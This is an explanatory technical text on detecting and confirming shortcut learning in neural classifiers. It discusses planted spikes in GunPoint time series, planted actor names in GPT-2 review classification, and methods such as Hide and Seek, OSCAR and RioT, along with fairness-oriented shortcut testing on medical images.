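2. Find the training pictures whose gradients point in the most similar direction. A training step on these pictures would affect the test picture most.
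3. For each of them, compute how this similarity responds to a small change in each pixel, and draw the result as a map.

The most influential training pictures were sheep with a red square, and the map marked the square. This is a single example, and Bacha and George were promoting their own method, but they also report that the square became more prominent in the maps as they added it to more of the sheep pictures. In a separate check on CIFAR-10, they took an influential training picture, kept only the 20% of pixels that their maps ranked highest, and trained the network on the result for one step. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.08 on average, whereas it rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels.

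The SAG score uses training series, so it doesn't have Grad-CAM's problem here. It would have that problem if a hospital bought a finished network without the training data and had to compute the score on its own recordings.

In the spiked models of Ibarra and colleagues, the test flagged class 0, whose series contain no spike, in only 4 of 24 data sets. A user with only spike-free recordings would therefore probably miss most of these shortcuts. This estimate is rough because class 1 recordings without a spike might behave differently. The network would misclassify many of them, and they would weigh heavily in the average.

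A miss isn't inevitable, however. One of the three invented networks with identical margins set off the alarm only for the class without the spike. It was sensitive to the place where a spike could appear, just as the networks trained on BlockMNIST were sensitive to the null block. The trained networks of Ibarra and colleagues don't seem to work that way very often.

### Planted words in film reviews

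In text, the counterpart to the spike is a single word that reveals the class. Bastings and colleagues (2022) planted artificial words of this kind and tested whether attribution methods ranked them as most important. According to the summary in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025), each method's success varied with the type of shortcut and depended strongly on the method's settings. A method's result on a spike at the first time step therefore may not hold for other shortcuts.

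Some of the variation probably comes from how researchers score each word. A language model represents each word by hundreds of numbers, so the gradient has hundreds of values per word, and different ways of combining them into one score can rank the words differently. This problem doesn't arise in single-channel series such as GunPoint, where each time step has only one gradient value.

Eshuijs and colleagues used a subtler signal. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another actor's name into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, or a little over 70 out of nearly 25,000.

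When the researchers put the "negative" actor's name into positive test reviews, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%, and when they put the "positive" actor's name into negative reviews, it fell from 70% to 33%. At a frequency of 1%, the model got almost every review with a misleading name wrong. When only nine in ten of the reviews with a given name belonged to the expected class, accuracy still fell by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 33 for a perfect indicator.

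A class average already dilutes a cue found in a fifth of the series, so it would hardly show one this rare. If a spike held the whole gradient in 3 of 1,000 series and the gradient in the others was spread evenly over 150 steps, the score would be about 0.01 with every series counted equally. GPT-2's case shows that a shortcut can be rare in training and still decide most of the predictions in which it appears. Nobody has shown that a time series network would learn from three spikes as readily as GPT-2 learned from 70 names.

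Eshuijs and colleagues traced the names' influence inside the model. They ran a review through it, replaced one internal component's output with its output when the review contains a neutral name, and measured how much the verdict shifted. Most of the effect passed through a few attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) in the last layers. These heads produced a verdict at the actor's name, before the model had processed the rest of the review. In one test, restoring only this route reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss that the misleading name had caused.

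They used these heads to build an attribution method that traces such early decisions back to individual words, and they report that it detects shortcuts well. To find the heads, they first had to know which names to replace.

### Hiding a concept and watching the output

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a gradient-free method of the same name that measures how much a classifier relies on a concept the user describes in words, such as "smiling". A separate model that links pictures with text selects the 50 pictures that best match the description and locates the concept in each. The method then covers that region and records how much the predicted probability of a class falls. The concept's score is the average fall across the pictures divided by the standard deviation of the falls.

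This measures reliance rather than sensitivity. Tokas and colleagues compared it with TCAV, which uses gradients inside the network, and with a method that trains a simpler, interpretable model to imitate the classifier. They used the effect of blacking out each concept's true region as the right answer. The table shows how well the rankings agreed with that answer, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

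| Pictures and network | Hide and Seek | TCAV | Best version of the imitation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet-18 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Faces, vision transformer | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Faces, ConvNeXt | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Scenes, ResNet-18 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Scenes, vision transformer | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Scenes, ConvNeXt | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Hide and Seek came first in every row, but Tokas and colleagues were testing their own method. The test favours it because they defined the right answer by covering regions, which is also how the method works. They acknowledge this objection and ran an additional experiment to address it. Agreement on scenes is modest for all the methods. The main experiments show that the method can rank concepts, but because they contain no planted shortcut, they don't show how often it would miss a shortcut or report one that isn't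 there.

The comparison is still somewhat relevant to premise 1, because TCAV's scores measure sensitivity to a concept and agreed only weakly with the effect of removing that concept. But TCAV measures sensitivity to a direction inside the network, not to individual input values, so the same weak agreement can't be assumed for input gradients.

In practice, Hide and Seek shares two limitations with the other methods. The user has to name the concept, so the method won't detect a hospital tag that nobody has thought of. The concept also has to occupy a region that the user can cover. Tokas and colleagues give lighting as an example of something their method can't handle, and for the same reason it would fail on a hum that runs through an entire recording.

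## Confirming a suspected shortcut by changing the data

Suppose a team trains a network on GunPoint without knowing about the planted spike. The score of class 1 is 0.2176, as in the experiment by Ibarra and colleagues, with the peak at the first of the 150 steps. A plot shows that class 1 series start with a higher value than class 0 series. The held-out series contain the spike too, so a network that relies on it can still classify them accurately. The team doesn't yet know whether the network relies on the first value, or whether relying on it would be a mistake. Experiments on the existing data can answer only the first question.

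### Adding, removing and moving the spike

The most direct test adds the spike to held-out class 0 series and counts how many the network then assigns to class 1. This is the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues, applied to a single time step. If most predictions change, the spike is enough to make the network predict class 1. GunPoint has about 75 test series per class. If no predictions change, the true rate at which the spike changes class 0 predictions is probably below 4%, since a rate of 4% would leave all 75 unchanged only about 5% of the time.

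A low count can hide a large effect. If the spike raises the margin of a typical class 0 series from −6 to −1, the decision stays the same although the network is now much less confident. The team should therefore record the margins as well as the decisions.

A high count can mislead if the added value is unrealistic. In the low-variance network, where the first step has a weight of 10 but hardly varies, a spike of height 2 would add 20 to the margin and move almost every class 0 series to class 1. Copying first values from real class 1 series is safer than inventing a spike.

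The opposite test replaces the spike in class 1 series with another value. Zero is a poor choice for GunPoint. Rescaling sets the mean of each series to zero, and that mean lies between the hand's resting position by the hip and its pointing position. The hand starts at rest, so a zero at the first step would create a new spike. Copying the value from the second step avoids this.

Ibarra and colleagues' unspiked test set is effectively a removal test with ideal replacements, because the original recordings supply the missing values. Accuracy on this test set was 49%.

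Adding the spike and removing it can give different results. Suppose the network assigns a series to class 1 if the series contains either the spike or a real feature of the class. Removing the spike from class 1 series then changes no decisions, because the real feature is still there, so a team that tried only removal would miss the shortcut. Adding the spike to class 0 series would expose it, because every decision would change to class 1.

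The team can test whether the spike's position matters by restoring the first value and putting the spike near the end of the series, where the hand is at rest again. If the network still predicts "class 1", it responds to spikes in general, and the team should look for them elsewhere in the data. This is quite possible in a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position. If the network predicts "class 0", its response probably depends on the start of the series, perhaps through the padding there.

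### Exchanging first values between series

Exchanging first values between series has the advantage that every value is real. There are two versions, which answer different questions:

- **Between classes.** Each class 0 series gets the first value of a class 1 series, and the other way round. The first value now indicates the wrong class. A network that relied only on the spike would get almost everything wrong.
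- **Within each class.** Each series gets the first value of another series in its class. The first value still indicates the right class but no longer belongs to the rest of the series. A network that relied on the spike would do as well as before.

The exchange within classes is especially useful for recognising a suppressor, such as the sensor offset. There, the classifier normally subtracts a recording's own offset d from s + d. After the exchange, it subtracts the offset d′ of a different recording, and the margin becomes

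m = s + d − d′.

Each offset has a standard deviation of 3, so the difference d − d′ has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2. Because the signal s is only 1 or −1, accuracy falls from 100% to 59%. An exchange between classes has the same effect, since the offsets have the same distribution in both. In the low-variance network, either exchange changes only about 5 decisions in 1,000.

A first value from a real recording may still not fit the series it is moved into. The two GunPoint actors produce noticeably different curves, so exchanging values between them could create a jump that the network reacts to. An exchange within classes would then reduce accuracy even without a suppressor. If the team knows who performed each movement, it can exchange values only between recordings of the same actor. It can also repeat the exchange at a nearby step with a small gradient. A similar drop in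 accuracy there would suggest that jumps caused the drop at the first value.

### Training a classifier on the first step alone

The team can also train a simple classifier, such as a single threshold, on the first values and test it on held-out series. With 150 test series, an accuracy above about 57% is significantly better than chance at the one-sided 5% level. The planted spike would allow nearly perfect accuracy.

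This test uses the data but not the suspect network, so a good result shows only that the shortcut was available, as it was in the 16 data sets that Ibarra and colleagues left out. A result near chance is evidence against a shortcut that relies on this step alone, but a cue made up of two values could still include this step.

Most steps in GunPoint are probably somewhat informative, since the whole movement differs between the classes. The team should therefore train the same simple classifier on each of the other steps separately and compare the accuracies. If the neighbouring steps reach 60%, a first step that reaches 98% is much more suspicious than one that reaches 65%.

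The same check works for information about how the data was collected, such as the date, device or technician. *ShortKit-ML* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical imaging, cites work in which the scanner model strongly predicted whether a patient had a hip fracture.

### Retraining without the first step

For the last test, the team gives the first step the same value in every series and trains a new network. Comparing its accuracy with the old network's on ordinary held-out data shows whether the rest of the series is enough for the task. If accuracy stays at 90%, the team may as well use the new network and avoid the risk. If it falls, the first value was useful, but the test doesn't show whether it was a shortcut or a real feature.

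The comparison is more informative on data where the first value is no longer linked to the class. For example, on the unspiked GunPoint test set, a network retrained without the first step should come close to the clean model's 90%, since it loses only one of 150 values.

If the team breaks the link by exchanging values between classes, any network that relies on the value at the first step will do badly, even if that value reflects a real difference between the classes. The retrained network will look better whether or not the difference is real, but only because the team built the test data on the assumption that the first value is worthless.

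Retraining also changes more than the team intends. If the planted spike were two steps wide, the new network could rely on the second step. Accuracy also varies with the random initial weights. Even for a fixed network, an accuracy of 90% on 150 test series has a standard error of about 2.4 points. A difference of two or three points between one old and one new network is therefore weak evidence that changing the data had an effect.

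Removing the first step from the data, instead of making it constant, puts the second step next to the padding when the network is retrained. If the network's design caused the original peak, the retrained network should also have a peak at the first step of the shortened data. This test doesn't work if the value at that step is also a cue, because the cue could cause a peak too.

### Five explanations of the same peak

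The next table shows the expected result of each test if a single explanation accounts for the whole peak. "Falls" and "same" refer to accuracy. Adding or removing real values follows the same pattern as the exchange between classes, unless the network has a second feature it can use instead.

| Test | Shortcut | Brief legitimate feature | Suppressor | Nearly constant step, large weight | Padding effect |
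|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange first values between classes | falls | falls | falls | same | same |
| Exchange first values within each class | same | same | falls | same | same |
| Classify by the first value alone | above chance | above chance | chance | chance | chance |
| Retrain without the first step, test on ordinary held-out data | same or falls | same or falls | falls | same | same |
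| Cut off the first step, retrain, compute the gradient profile | no peak at new first step | no peak at new first step | no peak at new first step | no peak at new first step | peak at new first step |
| Test the original network on data from the intended use | falls | same | same | same | same |

The padding column assumes that the first value is unrelated to the class and to the rest of the series. Swapping these values between series then leaves the data distribution unchanged, so average accuracy can't change, however large the gradient is. Some individual decisions may still change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which is why the table refers to accuracy.

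The exchange between classes separates the shortcut, the legitimate feature and the suppressor from the nearly constant step and the padding effect. The exchange within classes separates the suppressor from the other four, and cutting off the first step separates the padding effect from the other four. Together, these three tests distinguish every pair except the shortcut and the legitimate feature. The classifier on the first value separates those two from the other three without depending on the suspect network. Retraining on ordinary data reliably separates only the suppressor from the nearly constant step and the padding effect.

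The remaining pair, the shortcut and the legitimate feature, differ only in the bottom row, because the distinction between them is whether the value will still predict the class in future recordings. Adebayo and colleagues write that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

A small set of new recordings can reveal the drop in accuracy when a shortcut is as harmful as the one in GunPoint. Suppose the team makes 20 new recordings under the conditions in which it will use the network. If the network is still 90% accurate, it has about a 1% chance of getting 14 or fewer right, compared with about 98% if its accuracy has fallen to 50%. A shortcut that lowers accuracy by only five percentage points would take hundreds of recordings to detect.

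A drop alone doesn't prove that the first step caused it, since the new recordings may have other actors or a different camera. The team should also run the new recordings through the network retrained without the first step. If only the old network fails, the first step is the likely cause, but if both fail, there is another problem.

New recordings are sometimes unnecessary because someone knows where the value came from. For example, if a technician remembers switching the camera on by hand for one class and by remote control for the other, and the spike comes from the switch, the spike is a shortcut.

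The "same" result for the nearly constant step also holds only while conditions stay the same. If the standard deviation of the first value in the low-variance network rose from 0.001 to 0.1, perhaps because of a worse sensor, that step would contribute as much to the variance of the margin as the other 99 together. It still wouldn't be a shortcut, since it never predicted the class, but the alarm would have pointed to a real weakness.

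### OSCAR

Some suspected cues are hard to add or remove. A network that diagnoses chest X-rays might rely on signs of the patient's sex, which can be spread over the whole image. OSCAR, the median-rank method of Achara and colleagues, leaves the image unchanged and compares how three networks rank its regions:

1. the audited network,
2. a network for the same task whose training data has a similar mix of labels for both sexes,
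3. a network that predicts the patient's sex.

The main result is a partial correlation, which measures how far the rankings of the audited network (A) and the sex predictor (S) agree beyond what the balanced network (B) explains:

ρ(A,S | B) = (ρ_AS − ρ_AB · ρ_SB) / √((1 − ρ_AB²)(1 − ρ_SB²)).

If A and S correlate at 0.8, A and B at 0.5, and S and B at 0.4, the partial correlation is about 0.76.

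Achara and colleagues created networks with strong shortcuts by choosing training data in which the attribute almost determined the label. In the photographs and X-rays, 9,950 of 10,000 training images fitted the pattern. The partial correlations were high in every case, with small differences depending on how they divided the images:

| Task and attribute | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
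| Blond hair and gender, photographs | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Fluid around the lungs and sex, chest X-rays | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Alzheimer's disease and sex, brain scans | 0.89 | – |

When the researchers increased the share of exceptions in the training data to between 10% and 40%, the correlations moved towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the photographs. This is good evidence that the measure responds to how strongly the training data encourage the shortcut.

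A simpler measure barely distinguished the most biased network from the balanced one. A linear classifier trained to predict gender from the internal features of the ResNet50 for hair colour had an AUROC of 0.982 for the most biased network and 0.972 for the balanced one. The balanced network contained nearly as much information about gender but evidently relied on it much less, since it did far better on the group with the lowest accuracy.

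Matching rankings show only that two networks are sensitive to the same regions, not that they use the same information there. Achara and colleagues partly address this by intervening inside the network, weakening the features from regions linked to the shortcut and strengthening those from regions linked to the task. For the ResNet50 on photographs, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 21% to 75%, while masks with displaced regions left it at 21% on average. On X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose only from 26% to 30% for the ResNet50 and fell slightly for InceptionV3. The regions seem to matter for the photographs, but the evidence for the X-rays is weak.

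OSCAR needs a label for the suspected attribute, training data in which that attribute is not linked to the class, and images that show roughly the same thing in the same region. GunPoint meets the last condition reasonably well. But every class 1 training series has the spike and no class 0 series does, so the team has no balanced data for the second network.

A single time step may also have little effect on the correlation. Suppose the audited network and the attribute predictor both rank step 1 first among 150 steps, but their other ranks are unrelated. If each network ranks the steps the same way for every series, the shared first place raises the correlation by only about 0.02. The effect would be larger if the other ranks varied between series, because their medians would be closer together and step 1 would stand out more.

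### RioT and the metal press

A user who knows where a suspected shortcut lies can also train the network to ignore it. Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues (2025), in *Right on Time*, the paper that introduced the P2S data, do this with a method called RioT. For each series x, the user supplies a mask a(x), which is 1 at suspicious time steps and 0 elsewhere. Training then minimises the usual loss plus a penalty,

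L + λ · (1/D) · Σₓ Σₜ (eₜ(x) · aₜ(x))²,

where D is the number of series, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and e(x) is the attribution map, which they compute with a version of integrated gradients. The penalty makes large attributions costly inside the marked region. For a hum, the user can mark frequencies instead, and the method converts the attribution map to frequencies before applying the penalty.

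P2S contains measurements from a force sensor in a high-speed metal press. Each series covers one stroke and has 4,096 steps. The task is to tell normal runs from defective ones. The experimenters caused the defects by changing the hardness of a spring, which made the parts tear. The shortcut is the speed of the press. In the training data, the press makes 80, 100 or 150 strokes per minute in all normal runs and 175, 200 or 225 in all defective runs. In the test data, these speeds are swapped between the two classes.

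Kraus and colleagues marked the parts of the series where speed changes the friction or the impact. They trained a convolutional network five times under each condition:

| Training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Speed linked to the class, no penalty | 99% | 66% |
| Penalty on two marked regions | 96% | 78% |
| Penalty on all four marked regions | 95% | 82% |
| Same speeds in both classes | 97% | 95% |

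A network that relied only on speed would get every test series wrong, because the link is reversed there. The ordinary network's 66% accuracy therefore means that it also used real signs of a defect. The increase to 82% is probably not chance, although the unpenalised networks varied a lot (standard deviation 14 points). The difference between two and four marked regions is too small to be sure of with five runs.

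After the penalty on two regions, the attribution maps showed that the network had switched to other regions that also depend on speed. The same can happen when the GunPoint team retrains without the first step. In an experiment with sleep recordings, Kraus and colleagues planted one shortcut at particular time steps and another at a particular frequency. Test accuracy was 10% without a penalty, 24% with a penalty on the time steps, 4% with a penalty on the frequency, and 48% with both. A team that penalized only the frequency would have wrongly concluded that it was harmless.

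The evidence of a shortcut here is the improvement in test accuracy. The improvement in the maps doesn't count as evidence because RioT penalises attributions in the marked region, so they should shrink whether or not the region contained a shortcut. The accuracy improvement would not have appeared without test data that breaks the link between speed and defects.

P2S is a hard case for the SAG score because its four marked regions cover 1,090 steps, and a gradient spread evenly over them would give a score of about 0.001. For a single suspicious step, RioT adds little to what the team could get by making that step constant and retraining. RioT is more useful when a region contains both a shortcut and information the network needs, or when the shortcut is a frequency.

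### Varying how strongly a network encodes an attribute

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, change the network's internal features instead of its input or attribution maps. They give a diagnostic network a second output that predicts the patient's age. During training, they strengthen or reverse the gradient from this output, so the network encodes age more or less clearly. They then check whether networks that encode age more clearly are also more unfair, meaning their error rates depend more on age.

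For each data set, they trained 125 networks, using five random starts for each of 25 settings. To measure how clearly each network encodes age, they trained a simple age predictor on its features and recorded the predictor's error. A negative correlation between this error and unfairness indicates a shortcut, because it means that networks that encode age less clearly tend to be less unfair.

| Task and training data | Age difference between classes | Correlation |
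|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs, biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Fluid around the lungs, balanced | about 0 | 0.12 |
| Acne, original | 18.6 years | −0.18 |

The pattern for the X-rays is convincing because the correlation was strongest where the researchers had strengthened the link and not significant where they had removed it. Networks with an age error of about nine years were almost perfectly fair after training on balanced data, but very unfair after training on biased data. So here, too, how much information a network contains about an attribute is a poor guide to whether the network relies on it.

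Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut doesn't explain the unfair results for acne, because the correlation of −0.18 was not significant (p = 0.07). But it is close to the −0.22 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data (p = 0.016). A safer conclusion is that both tests show at most a weak effect.

They also define a shortcut differently. Age really does affect the risk of many diseases, so a network's use of it may be justified. They therefore count an effect of age as a shortcut if it makes the network less fair without considerably improving its performance, and let the user decide what "considerably" means. With this definition, the test doesn't need data from the place of use, but it measures only fairness and performance on the existing data. A network could pass and still perform poorly at a hospital where age and disease are related differently.

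For the GunPoint team, the equivalent would be a second output that predicts whether a series has a spike. But in the training data, every class 1 series has a spike and no class 0 series does, so training the network to discard information about the spike would also make it discard information about the class. The team would first need some class 1 series without a spike or some class 0 series with one.
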